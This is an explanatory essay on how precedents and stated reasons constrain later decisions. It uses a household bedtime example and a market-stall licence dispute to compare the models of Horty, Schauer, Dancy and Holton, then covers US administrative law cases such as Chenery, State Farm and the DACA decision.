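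Max goes to bed in all three versions, and the facts are the same in each. Whether he has grounds for appeal depends only on the reason Jack states. Even if Max wins, he may get only a fresh decision, as in a successful judicial review, and Jack can then refuse again because of the homework. Horty's check also can't detect a pretext, because it compares stated reasons. A father who was really annoyed about the dinner can protect himself from an appeal by mentioning only the homework from the start.

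Jack's decision also binds Jo. By citing homework, he ranked unfinished homework above being nine and having done one's chores. If Emma skips her homework next week, Jo can't let her stay up simply because she is nine, but she could if it were Emma's birthday, a reason neither parent has weighed yet. The family builds up a shared ranking of reasons in this way, without anyone writing a set of bedtime rules.

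A reason that cites fewer facts binds the decider in more cases. Suppose a ten-year-old cousin comes to stay, has no chores to do and doesn't finish dinner. The cousin can rely on Emma's case because Jo cited only age, but couldn't if Jo had said "because you're nine and you've done your chores". An official who wants more freedom in later cases therefore has a motive to list every point in a successful applicant's favour, even if one was enough.

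### Looking only at outcomes

Some theorists ignore stated reasons altogether and look only at the facts and the result. On the *a fortiori* model, from the Latin for "with stronger reason", a precedent settles a new case only if every difference between the two leaves the new one at least as strong for the side that won. This is close to Lücke's proposal for comparing cases directly. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states the test in terms of factors. If W is the set of factors that favoured the winner of the old case and L the set that favoured the loser, a new case with facts Y must come out the same way when

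W ⊆ Y and M ⊆ L

where M is the set of factors in Y that count against that side. The new case must contain everything that helped the earlier winner, and nothing harmful that the earlier winner didn't also face.

This model doesn't help Max. His unfinished homework makes his case weaker than Emma's, so Jack may refuse him for any reason, including the dinner. It doesn't help the cousin either, because Emma had done her chores.

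Horty treats this model as a special case of his own. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that the reason model becomes this one if every court's reason consists of all the factors that favoured the winner. That is a sensible way to read a decision given without reasons, such as the one-sentence judgment in *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, because a reader who can't tell which of the winner's points mattered has to allow that all of them might have. The decision still constrains later courts, but less than an explained one would.

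The four models give these results for Max:

| Model | Jack refuses because of the homework | Jack refuses because of the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Max wins his appeal | Max wins his appeal |
| Rule that later courts may narrow | Max loses | Max wins |
| Reason model | Max loses | Max wins |
| A fortiori model | Max loses | Max loses |

### If the two models agree, what is left of the difference?

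The narrowing-rule model and the reason model give Max the same answers, and Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proves that two such models are always equivalent, whatever the number of cases. In the household example, Jack can refuse Max only by narrowing Jo's rule, adding "unless" and his reason for refusing. The narrowed rule must still let Emma stay up, and it does unless Jack's reason was also true of her. The reason model's check for conflicting rankings tests the same condition.

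Horty asks why Jack has to keep to the Raz/Simpson conditions even when he could write a better rule. The result shows that any other change would contradict or discard a ranking that Jack agreed to respect. If he raised the age to ten, for example, he would be denying that Emma's age outweighed her unfinished dinner.

A defender of rules can also use Horty's proof to argue that a ranking of reasons is only a set of rules in different notation. McBride (2018) makes a similar argument against Lamond in *No Reasons*. He argues that the core of Lamond's account permits the same decisions as Raz's account, that Lamond describes Raz's account inaccurately, and that Lamond, unlike Raz, needs contestable assumptions to reach those decisions. In McBride's view, Lamond goes further than Raz only on how legal doctrine develops, and that part is mistaken. Horty's proof makes the claim of equivalence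 more credible because his model is closely related to Lamond's. But two theories can permit the same decisions and still differ in how well they explain what judges are doing.

Horty defends the ranking on that ground. A judge using it can give each reason in a new case the weight it seems to deserve, except where earlier courts have already fixed the order. On the rule account, the judge must also redraft old rules, which few judges would recognise as a description of their work. The ranking also distinguishes more clearly between distinguishing a case, which adds to the ranking, and overruling one, which reverses part of it. On the rule account, both look like amendments. Horty further claims that rankings are the real mechanism by which precedents constrain courts. This claim is harder to assess because the two accounts permit the same decisions, so those decisions can't be evidence for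 or against it.

Horty shows how to restate his model using defeasible rules, which hold unless something stronger defeats them. "Children of nine can stay up" is a rule of that sort. Jo's ranking is also general, because it covers any child of nine or over with an unfinished dinner until someone raises a new consideration. Schauer has argued that giving a reason always involves some generality of this kind. But Jo could decide Emma's case without foreseeing homework, birthdays or cousins, and Jack can still hold her to what she decided. A licensing officer with no complete definition of "suitable" could work in the same way.

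### How easily a court can find a difference

The household example has four factors, so only sixteen fact situations are possible. CATO, a computer program for arguing about US trade-secret law, uses 26 factors, thirteen for each side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon 2021) lists them all. Since each factor can be present or absent, there are 2²⁶, or 67,108,864, possible situations. With so many, a lawyer who wants to distinguish a precedent can usually find a difference between it and the new case.

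One of Bench-Capon's cases is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. He finds three factors in Mason's favour: Mason had taken security measures, the product was unique, and the defendants knew the recipe was confidential. Mason won, although Bench-Capon also finds two factors against him: he had disclosed the recipe in negotiations, and other people could have worked it out from the drink.

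On the a fortiori model, his victory settles only the cases that contain all three of his favourable factors and no unfavourable ones beyond his two. The other ten favourable factors and the two unfavourable ones can each be present or absent, so the decision settles 2¹², or 4,096, situations, which is one in every 16,384. The reason model settles somewhat more. The court's discussion of secrecy did not mention that the drink was unique, so Bench-Capon leaves uniqueness out of the reason. If the reason consists of the other two favourable factors, the decision settles 8,192 situations, or one in every 8,192.

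These figures make precedent look weaker than it is. Many of the combinations are impossible, such as taking security measures and taking none. New disputes also tend to resemble old ones, and precedents accumulate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) illustrates this with a ban on vehicles. If a court holds that the ban covers a moped because the danger of a fast motor outweighs people's enjoyment of riding mopeds, it has largely settled the case of a motorised scooter that presents the same danger. Each such decision leaves lawyers less room to argue about what "vehicle" means.

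Horty's reason model sets no minimum weight for a new factor. If an untidy bedroom counts against TV at all, Jack can refuse Max on that ground alone, and his decision will be consistent with Emma's case. Lamond's account would require Jack to honestly believe that the bedroom made the difference. Horty's model relies on Jack to weigh the factors sensibly but gives no way to show that he hasn't. It can therefore identify some decisions that contradict a precedent, but passing its test is weak evidence that a decision is fair.

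Bench-Capon's remedy is to compare cases one issue at a time. If a rival bribes an employee to get a secret that a company has protected, then argues that anyone could have worked it out from the product, the company can cite *Mason*. The rival can truthfully reply that *Mason* involved a breach of confidence and no bribery, but that difference has no bearing on whether the information was secret. When a lawyer treats whether there was a trade secret and how the rival got it as separate issues, the rival can't use the difference to distinguish *Mason* on the first. The company can then rely on the Alabama court's statement that ease of copying did not by itself defeat Mason's claim.

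The remedy depends on how someone sorts the factors. To make *Mason* fit, Bench-Capon had to count security measures as evidence both that the information was valuable and that its owner had kept it secret. He gives his reasons and warns readers not to rely on his analysis in court. An advocate might sort the factors differently to defend a client.

### Precedents that contradict each other

Horty's basic definitions work best when the existing cases are consistent, but real cases may not be. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another loses, although the loser had more factors in their favour and fewer against. A third plaintiff, whose case falls between the two, must then both win and lose.

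Lawyers can resolve conflicts between precedents in ways that the basic model can't, because it treats all courts as equals. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the court hierarchy and the order in which courts decided the cases. If a court overlooked a binding decision from a higher court, lawyers say it decided *per incuriam*, or through lack of care, and later courts can disregard its ruling. These additions make the model more realistic, but they also require a later court to decide which precedents count before it compares reasons.

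### Features that come in degrees

A factor is either present or absent, but some features vary by degree, such as how much dinner a child leaves or, in law, the age of a conviction or the length of a clean record. Horty found that his definitions seemed at first to extend naturally to such features, but that the ranking of reasons then needed refining.

Suppose that Emma did five chores on the night of her request, that Jo still cited only her age, and that the ten-year-old cousin did four. Jack refuses the cousin for having done fewer than five chores. Jo never weighed that reason, because it did not apply to Emma, so the refusal passes the check. Jack can do the same with any feature on which a new child falls even slightly short of Emma, including features that Jo never relied on. Jo's choice to cite age alone then makes no practical difference, and the reason model gives the same results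 as the a fortiori model. To prevent this, somebody has to say which differences of degree are large enough to count as new reasons.

### Who decides what counts as a factor?

All these comparisons rely on a list of factors drawn up in advance. CATO's designers based theirs largely on a published restatement of American tort law. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) objects that researchers usually treat such lists as fixed, even though courts recognise new factors as technology and social values change.

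Somebody also has to choose how broadly to describe each factor. Montrose's objection to Goodhart, that a particular snail belongs to many classes of thing, applies here too. Jo said that Emma could stay up because she was now nine. This might mean that Emma was nine or over, was old enough to get up for school without trouble, or had recently had a birthday. Max can rely on the first description but perhaps not on the others, and he and Jack will disagree about which one Jo meant.

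In Rosa's dispute over the market stall, the result could depend on which factors are on the list. Suppose the High Court had held that a trader was suitable, despite having lost a licence over waste, because he had years of clean inspections. The council could not then refuse Rosa, who has six years of clean inspections, merely because of her 2022 revocation. It could still cite the difficulty of keeping a hot-food stall clean, if the earlier trader sold socks. It could also cite her eight months' residence, consistently with the precedent, if short residence is on the list as a factor against applicants. Rosa objects that residence should not be on the list, and to support that objection she has to argue about the purpose of the licensing statute.

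## Can a decider cite reasons without committing to a general rule?

Suppose the licensing officer gave Rosa only one reason for refusing her a licence, that she had lost one in 2022 over food waste. A month later she learns that the officer has licensed Tom, who also lost a licence over food waste. When she complains, the officer answers that the letter dealt only with her case and set no rule about food waste.

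Frederick Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), argues that deciders can't get off so lightly. He first made the argument in a 1995 article called "Giving Reasons". Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports.
2. Someone who sincerely gives a reason therefore accepts that it also counts in the other cases it covers.
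3. Other people may reasonably rely on a reason that a decider has given, much as they rely on a promise.
4. So a decider who gives a reason takes on a presumptive commitment to follow it in later cases, including cases that nobody has yet imagined.

A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one on any other day with that forecast. Schauer also imagines telling a friend that he gives money to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend then asks him to support another charity that does the same. Schauer may still say no, perhaps because the charities differ in some other way or because he has run out of money, but he owes the friend an explanation.

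If Schauer is right, a reasoned decision already contains something like a rule. The officer has in effect written that losing a licence over food waste counts against any applicant, including Tom.

The premise about reliance is the weakest one when the decider isn't a court. Lawyers study published judgments and plan around them, but perhaps nobody except Rosa ever read her letter, and she hardly planned around it. The premise about sincerity works even if nobody relied on the stated reasons. If the officer doesn't think food waste counts against other traders, it is hard to see why it counted against Rosa.

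A decider who cites a reason commits to a general rule, but only presumptively. A doctor who prescribes a statin for one patient's high cholesterol has a reason to do the same for similar patients, but other reasons may outweigh it. Schauer says that in court this commitment shifts the burden of argument in practice. A lawyer who wants judges to disregard their own earlier words has to persuade them to do so, while the opponent can cite those words.

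Some philosophers doubt that a presumption of this kind amounts to a rule. In his theory of rules, Schauer distinguished judges who presumptively follow rules from judges who weigh everything afresh in each case, including the benefits of following rules, such as predictability. Postema argued in *Positivism, I Presume?* (1991) that nobody could tell the two apart. His criticism applies to reasons too. If he is right, the officer's earlier reason is one more consideration when Tom applies, though perhaps a weighty one.

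### A reason the Supreme Court did not keep to

In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court considered clauses in house deeds that excluded buyers by race. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private individuals, so the Court had to explain what the state had done wrong. It answered that private discrimination becomes the state's own action whenever the state enforces it through its laws and courts.

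That reason covers far more than house deeds, because states also enforce wills, contracts and the law of trespass. Under the Court's reasoning, the Constitution would restrain police who removed Black demonstrators from a lunch counter at the owner's request. It would also restrain judges who enforced a will that left money to someone only if he married within "the Hebrew faith", as Massachusetts judges did in 1955.

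The Supreme Court didn't accept these consequences. In several 1960s cases about sit-in demonstrators, according to Schauer, it carefully avoided mentioning *Shelley* or its reasoning. Lawyers call a decision unprincipled when a court gives a reason that it then declines to follow, and they often cite *Shelley* as an example.

One explanation is that judges choose their words with a single dispute in front of them. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), agrees with Schauer that a vivid case can seem more typical than it is, so a reason that fits it well may fit later cases badly. She is more hopeful than he is about correcting this, because judges also read old cases in search of precedents and analogies, which shows them a wider range of situations than the one in court. Both advise judges to decide on narrow grounds until they have seen more cases.

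One can also defend the Court's results without defending its failure to explain them. Perhaps state enforcement matters a great deal when it stops a willing seller from selling to a willing buyer, and less when it carries out a dead person's wishes. The justices could have said so, and lawyers could then have debated whether the distinction was sound.

### When the same feature counts differently

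The philosopher Jonathan Dancy accepts that a feature cited in one case can appear in another, but he denies that it must count the same way there. In his entry on moral particularism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls this view holism about reasons. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It then gives you no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even one that is outweighed.

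Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. If an act is illegal, that usually counts against doing it, but it may count in favour if the point is to protest against a law that intrudes on private life. In Tom's case, perhaps the refuse collectors were on strike and his town revoked the licence of every food trader in the street. His revocation would then be no evidence of how he runs a stall, and the officer could sensibly ignore it. Horty's reason model of precedent doesn't allow for this, because it assigns each factor permanently to one side.

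On this view, people who cite reasons are not implicitly applying principles. When someone says "that is stealing, and therefore wrong," Dancy takes them to mean only that this act is wrong and that its being stealing makes it wrong. He does not think they are leaving out a premise that stealing is always wrong. The officer's letter to Rosa can be read the same way.

A generalist can reply by putting the missing conditions into the reason. The reason against a trader then becomes a revocation over food waste *for which the trader was to blame*, and the officer can add more conditions as awkward cases arise. Dancy objects that these conditions enable a reason to count but are not part of it. If I promised to help you, my promise is a reason to help. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is an enabling condition, which has to be true for the promise to count, and not a further reason to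 help. He thinks a complete list of such conditions would guarantee that there was a reason somewhere in it, but that nobody needs the guarantee to have the reason.

Dancy may well be right about what a reason is, but the enabling conditions are often the most useful thing the officer could write down for Rosa. If she knows that blame matters, she can bring evidence that her waste contractor failed to turn up.

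Dancy accepts that when a feature counts one way in one case and another way in a similar case, something must explain the change. He is less definite about whether the person judging must be able to explain it. A generalist might require a principle that separates the two cases, while a particularist might require only some reason for treating them differently. Others would require only that a relevant difference exist, even if the person judging can't identify it. That might be enough for a private moral judgment, but an official with a duty to give reasons needs to tell Rosa what the difference is.

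### Rules that end with "unless"

In 1961 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of someone who promises to visit a friend but, when the day comes, could keep the promise only by neglecting someone who is dangerously ill. Everyone agrees that this is a good enough reason not to go, though nobody could list all such reasons in advance. Hart argued that people still aren't free to break promises as they like, because "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule".

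Hart didn't explain how to complete the "unless". A full list of exceptions is impossible if they have no end, and "unless there is reason not to" is trivial. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule* (2010), looks for something in between. He adds a clause to every rule, which he calls "That's it", and the same clause to every argument that uses the rule. For theft, the argument goes:

1. Jones dishonestly took someone else's property, intending to keep it for good.
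2. Anyone who does this is guilty of theft, if That's it.
3. That's it.
4. So Jones is guilty of theft.

"That's it" means that no further facts and legal rule supersede the ones in the argument. One rule supersedes another when it has all of the other's conditions plus at least one more, and its verdict is incompatible. Suppose there is a rule that people who take property *under duress* are not guilty. If someone threatened Jones, "that's it" is false and the argument fails. If nobody threatened him, the duress rule doesn't apply. Unless another exception applies, Jones is guilty and the judge isn't free to decide otherwise. The rule against taking property can therefore bind the judge even though nobody can list all its exceptions.

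Holton doesn't expect judges to reach decisions by working through such arguments, since nobody could check every possible exception first. He thinks their role is to confirm a judge's first reaction and justify the decision to others. The licensing officer can likewise decide about Rosa before working out a rule and still owe her an argument of this form.

But judges can create exceptions. When a judge distinguishes an old case, the new decision becomes a legal rule that supersedes the old one. A rule about when judges may do this would need its own "That's it" clause, and so would any rule above that. Holton concedes that the legal rules alone would let a judge decide any case either way. He thinks judges are held back by their attitudes to what counts as a legitimate distinction. He also cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to live up to the way they present their behavior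 in public, and judges justify themselves more publicly than most people do.

This is plausible for a supreme court, but a licensing officer who writes private letters faces much less of that pressure. Holton explains how an open-ended rule can bind a conscientious decider. Rosa also needs a way to challenge a careless or dishonest one.

Rosa gets some help from the old legal maxim in Holton's title. Lucius Cornelius Balbus, from what is now Cadiz, had received Roman citizenship, and his enemies challenged it in court. They pointed out that Rome's treaties with several other peoples prohibited granting them citizenship. Cicero, defending Balbus, answered that nobody would have written those prohibitions unless foreigners could normally become citizens, and the treaty with Balbus's city contained no such clause. Balbus kept his citizenship. If the officer tells Rosa that Tom was "an exception",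 she can likewise argue that the officer must have had a general policy, and ask what it was.

### Explaining the difference

Rosa can say different things about Tom under each of the three accounts. On Schauer's account, she can say that the officer began with a presumption against Tom and must show what overcame it. On Dancy's, she can ask what changed the way a revocation counted. On Holton's, she can ask the officer to name a further fact about Tom and accept that the same fact would help other traders. In practice, she can ask much the same question each time, which is how Tom differs from her.

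A decider can therefore owe an explanation whenever two cases share a cited feature but get different verdicts, without owing a complete rule. That explanation is itself a reason, so the same duty applies to it. Suppose the officer explains the difference by saying that Tom has signed a contract for daily waste collection, but Rosa has signed one too. The officer must now find a difference between the contracts, or some other difference between the traders, and Rosa can check each new answer for false facts and irrelevant features. The officer still hasn't defined "suitable", but has fewer and fewer grounds for treating them differently.

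In the California case of *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), judges used a comparison like this to reject a rule. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) recounts that a child died in a car accident while the child's mother and sister watched. Both claimed compensation for emotional distress. Courts had come to allow such claims from people in the "zone of danger", where the car might have hit them. The sister had been inside the zone and the mother had not, although she was close enough to see everything vividly. The court thought this made the rule plainly arbitrary and allowed the mother's claim.

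The court then declined to write a new rule. It instead offered guidelines based on how near the claimant was to the accident, whether she saw it directly, and how closely she was related to the victim. Judge Burke dissented. He asked how near the claimant had to be, how close the relationship had to be, and how soon the distress had to appear. He said trial judges would have to answer these questions even though his own court could avoid them.

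The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron turns this sort of complaint into a general duty, arguing that the rule of law requires a court to make clear to the parties and the public the general norm behind its decision. Otherwise they cannot be sure that the law, rather than the judge's own opinion, decided the case. Stevens agrees that people eventually need clear rules but denies that every judgment must supply one. A judge may be confident of a result, and able to argue for it, before knowing how to word a good rule. A badly worded rule could become entrenched, so it may be better to set out the reasons candidly and let later courts find the rule.

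Stevens has the stronger argument when a court is dealing with a new problem, but this approach leaves later claimants unsure how their cases will be decided. After *Dillon*, an aunt who reached the scene a minute later would have known which features to argue about. She could have compared herself with the mother and made a court explain any difference, but she couldn't have known whether she would win.

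Not every difference between two cases justifies treating them differently. Gowder (2016), in *The strong version of the rule of law*, points out that "treat like cases alike" gives officials no guidance by itself, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. A law that reserves the front seats of a bus for disabled people and a law that sends Black passengers to the back both rely on differences that exist. We have to appeal to moral and political values to see that only disability is relevant to where people sit.

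Gowder's own test is whether the different treatment can be justified by public reasons, which are reasons an official could offer to everyone affected as free and equal citizens. The officer could tell Rosa that Tom has a better collection contract, but not that Tom is an old friend. Gowder takes the standard from a community's shared understandings. This makes it easier to apply than an abstract idea of reasonableness, but the test will also reflect any prejudice in those understandings.

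### How a clever decider can escape

An officer acting in bad faith can always point to some difference between two cases. Dancy admits the same of people who want to make exceptions in their own favour, and his remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. This is good advice for an honest officer, but Rosa can't make a dishonest one follow it.

The officer can also prepare for Tom's application by refusing Rosa "in all the circumstances" and citing the type of food, the crowded street and her short residence as well as the revocation. A longer list of reasons binds a decider in fewer cases. In a remark that Stevens quotes, the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia complained that nobody could show two decisions under a totality-of-the-circumstances test to be inconsistent, any more than two jury verdicts. Rosa's best response is to ask which of the listed features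 would have been enough for a refusal without the others.

Deciders can give narrow reasons in good faith. Schauer thinks that a court may limit its explanation because it understands that its words will bind it in cases it can't yet foresee. To an outsider, this caution looks much like evasion. A series of decisions would help distinguish the two, because a decider who is learning from cases should be able to say more about the standard after fifty cases than after one.

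The simplest way to avoid committing to a general rule is to say nothing, as the Supreme Court did about *Shelley* in the sit-in cases. Rosa can ask for an explanation only if she knows about Tom, and she can insist on one only if someone with authority will make the officer answer. US courts require agencies to explain a change of policy, but an officer whose past decision letters are kept private will rarely have to explain anything.

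### Agreeing on a result without agreeing on a principle

Members of a panel may support the same decision for different reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, writes that judges often handle this by making what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on who wins and on a modest reason but leave the deeper principle open. For example, people can agree that the law should protect an endangered species even if some believe we have duties to nature, others worry about ecological stability, and others hope the species will yield a medicine.

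Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer on the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts. Breyer said the commission relied on history because it couldn't work out a rational scheme when there were good arguments on opposite sides. He said that if people ranked all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, their lists wouldn't match their friends' lists.

Judges also have many cases and little time, and they have to keep working together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) says that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular that they can all accept. He thinks judges show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments when a case doesn't require it.

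Schauer's argument still applies to a panel that avoids philosophy, because even a modest reason can commit the panel in a great many cases. *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword* (Sunstein, 1996) distinguishes shallow rulings, which avoid deep theory, from narrow ones, which decide little beyond the case at hand. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is shallow, since people can accept it without any theory of punishment, but it isn't narrow, since it applies to every driver on the road.

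Sunstein admits these agreements have "obvious disadvantages", and one is that they can hide disagreements a litigant needs to know about. Suppose three councillors hear Rosa's application and all vote to refuse it because of the food waste. One is worried about rats, another about how the street looks, and the third wants to deter traders from breaking licence conditions. Their letter mentions only the waste. Rosa's collection contract is a good answer to the first two, who are a majority, but it does little to answer the third. She can't tell from the letter how close she is to winning.

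If the councillors had to agree on one deeper reason, they might fail to decide or invent a reason that none of them holds. Sunstein advises staying at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case and going higher only if necessary. Rosa can make it necessary by arguing that the contract removes the problem. To answer her properly, the councillors would have to say why waste mattered to each of them.

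## What must a US agency say, and how does a court test it?

Suppose Rosa moves to the United States and asks a federal agency for a permit to sell hot food in a national park. The agency turns her down, and she wants to know why. Her right to an answer comes mainly from the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a 1946 statute that governs nearly all federal agencies. (State and local licensing offices have their own laws.)

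The Act requires only short explanations. Under section 555(e), an agency that denies a written request must promptly notify the applicant and give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". It can omit the statement if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. An agency that makes a general rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, and then issue a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

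Section 706 (*Scope of review*, United States Code, 2011) directs courts to set aside agency action they find "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The section doesn't use the word "reasons", but judges built modern arbitrary-and-capricious review on this phrase, and under that test they set aside action that an agency has not reasonably explained.

Even a brief statement must contain some reasoning. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), the Drug Enforcement Administration had told a record company in a single sentence that the company had not adequately supported its claim that it could not afford to post a bond. The federal appeals court in Washington said this was a conclusion, not a reason. It let the refusal stand only because officials had recorded their reasons in internal memos at the time. A form marked "unsuitable" has the same defect, so Rosa's case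 might depend on what is in the file.

### Only the reasons given at the time

The most distinctive American rule about reasons comes from a dispute over a utility company's preferred stock. The company's managers had bought the stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them convert it on the same terms as other shareholders, relying on old court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust.

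In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Commission had misread those decisions. The Commission might have had good reasons drawn from its experience with reorganisations, but it had not given them, so the Court sent the case back. The Commission refused the managers again, this time relying on its own powers and experience, and the Court upheld the refusal in 1947.

Under the Chenery rule, a court judges an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave for it. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Stack's summary that it matters who supplies the justification and when. Congress gave the decision to the agency, so a judge who thinks up a better reason, or accepts one from the agency's lawyers, is upholding a decision the agency never made. Canadian courts apply a similar restriction under *Vavilov*.

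A court that finds the reasons inadequate usually remands the decision (sends it back to the agency). It may also vacate the decision, so that it has no effect in the meantime. The managers in *Chenery* won their first case but lost in the end, and the same could happen to Rosa. Still, the agency had to commit to a ground it was willing to defend, and the managers had a second chance to challenge the decision.

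### Airbags and automatic seat belts

The leading case on what counts as an adequate reason is about car safety. In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seat belts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to two devices that protect people who do nothing. These were the airbag and the automatic belt, which is fixed to the car door and closes around the passenger.

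The department issued about sixty rulemaking notices on the subject. For a time it let manufacturers install an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress prohibited any standard that relied on it. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation suspended the plan for automatic protection because he expected the public to resist it. His successor revived the plan in 1977, with the requirement to begin with large cars in the 1982 model year. Manufacturers could choose airbags or automatic belts. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

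In 1981, under a new president, the agency repealed the requirement before it took effect. It had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. They now planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and most of those belts would be easy to detach. A driver who detached one would have to reconnect it by hand, like an ordinary belt. The agency said it could no longer predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, so it could not justify a cost of about $1 billion. It also feared that an expensive and useless rule would turn people against safety regulation.

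The insurer State Farm challenged the repeal, which the Supreme Court found arbitrary and capricious. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote that judges must not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He listed four failings that would normally make a rule arbitrary. Three of them closely match challenges Rosa could make to her refusal.

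| Failing | Kind of challenge | In the seat-belt case |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider | Irrelevant feature | Not found |
| Entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem | Ignored feature | No discussion of requiring airbags |
| Giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | False fact | Assuming that belts without a detachable buckle would anger drivers as the interlock had |
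| Giving an explanation too implausible to reflect a difference in view or expertise | Loosely, a stated reason that was not the operative one | Not found |

The fourth match is loose because a court can reject a reason as implausible without finding out why the agency actually acted. Proving that a stated reason is a pretext normally takes evidence from outside the agency's explanation, as it did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about a citizenship question on the census.

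A better example of the first failing is *Judulang v. Holder* (2011). The Board of Immigration Appeals had let long-term residents ask to avoid deportation only if the legal ground for deporting them closely matched one in a separate list of grounds for refusing entry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), the Court rejected the policy because this comparison had nothing to do with whether someone should be deported or with running the immigration system.

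### The option nobody discussed

All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, an option it had not discussed in even one sentence. If automatic belts would fail because people detached them, the obvious answer was to stop accepting such belts and require airbags, which the agency still considered effective.

The lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons in court, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. These may have been good reasons, but White refused to consider them because the agency had not given them when it acted. He added that agencies need not discuss every imaginable alternative, but airbags were already one of two approved ways to meet the standard.

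The justices split five to four over automatic belts. Surveys had found that drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits used ordinary belts 34% of the time and automatic ones 84% of the time. The agency discounted the surveys because the cars had devices that discouraged people from detaching the belts and their buyers were not typical drivers. Justice White accepted that experts could make this judgment, but he thought the agency had overlooked inertia. Many people forget to wear ordinary belts, while someone who reconnects an automatic belt once is protected on every later trip until they detach it again. The agency could repeal a rule because it was unsure the rule would work, but it had to explain why it was unsure.

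Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough. The agency expected only a small increase in belt use and did not think that was worth the money. He also wrote that the change seemed related to the election of a president from another party, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again.

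Rehnquist identified the main difficulty with the test in his opinion. The majority found a weakness in the agency's prediction of how many people would use the belts and told the agency to reconsider, without giving an estimate of its own. A judge who wants to stop a policy can nearly always find such a weakness. The airbag ruling is easier to defend, because a reader can see, without any opinion about cars, that the agency never mentioned an option it had already approved.

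The remand led a new Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, to bring the requirement back in 1984, though she would have dropped it if enough states had passed seat-belt laws. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory.

### Explaining a change of mind

White also held that an agency reversing a settled policy must give a "reasoned analysis" for the change. This requirement resembles the challenge that a decision conflicts with an earlier one. His opinion left open whether an agency needs a stronger reason to change a policy than to adopt one.

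The Supreme Court answered this question in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years, the Federal Communications Commission had not treated a single, unscripted swear word on television as indecent. It changed this policy in 2004, then criticised Fox over two live awards shows where celebrities had sworn. The Court upheld the change by five votes to four. The Commission had no study showing that one swear word harms children, but Justice Antonin Scalia thought it unreasonable to demand an experiment that exposed children to indecent broadcasts.

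The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) restates the test in two steps. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If so, it asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing position and gave good reasons for the new policy. Those reasons need not be better than the old ones. But the agency must take account of people who seriously relied on the old policy, and under *Fox* it must explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact.

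The doctrine gives legal force to part of Schauer's argument that giving a reason creates a presumptive commitment. An agency can abandon its earlier reasons but can't pretend it never gave them. This commitment is weaker than the one Schauer describes, because a new administration can meet the test with a reason its predecessor considered and found less persuasive.

### People who relied on the old policy

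Reliance was the deciding issue in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Since 2012, the DACA programme had let people whose parents had brought them to the country illegally as children apply for protection from deportation and permission to work. In 2017, after the Attorney General advised that the programme was illegal, the department announced that it would end it. About 700,000 people were enrolled at the time.

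Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, found the same kind of gap in the department's reasoning as in the seat-belt case. The legal objection mainly concerned the benefits that came with the programme, such as work permits. The department never considered withdrawing those benefits while still declining to deport people. It also failed to consider that people had started degrees, careers and families in the expectation that they could stay. Roberts required the department only to weigh these interests.

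Nine months after the original decision, a new Secretary wrote a memo with further reasons for ending DACA. Roberts refused to consider them. After a remand, he said, an agency may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but it can't attach new reasons to the old decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on after-the-fact reasons exists to stop lawyers from inventing justifications in court, but this memo came from the head of the department.

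Kavanaugh's objection has some force, since the department could have achieved the same thing by reissuing the decision with the memo attached. But the Secretary would have had to take responsibility for a new decision, and people could have challenged it on its actual grounds. The administration left office seven months after the ruling without ending the programme.

### Marketing plans that nobody read

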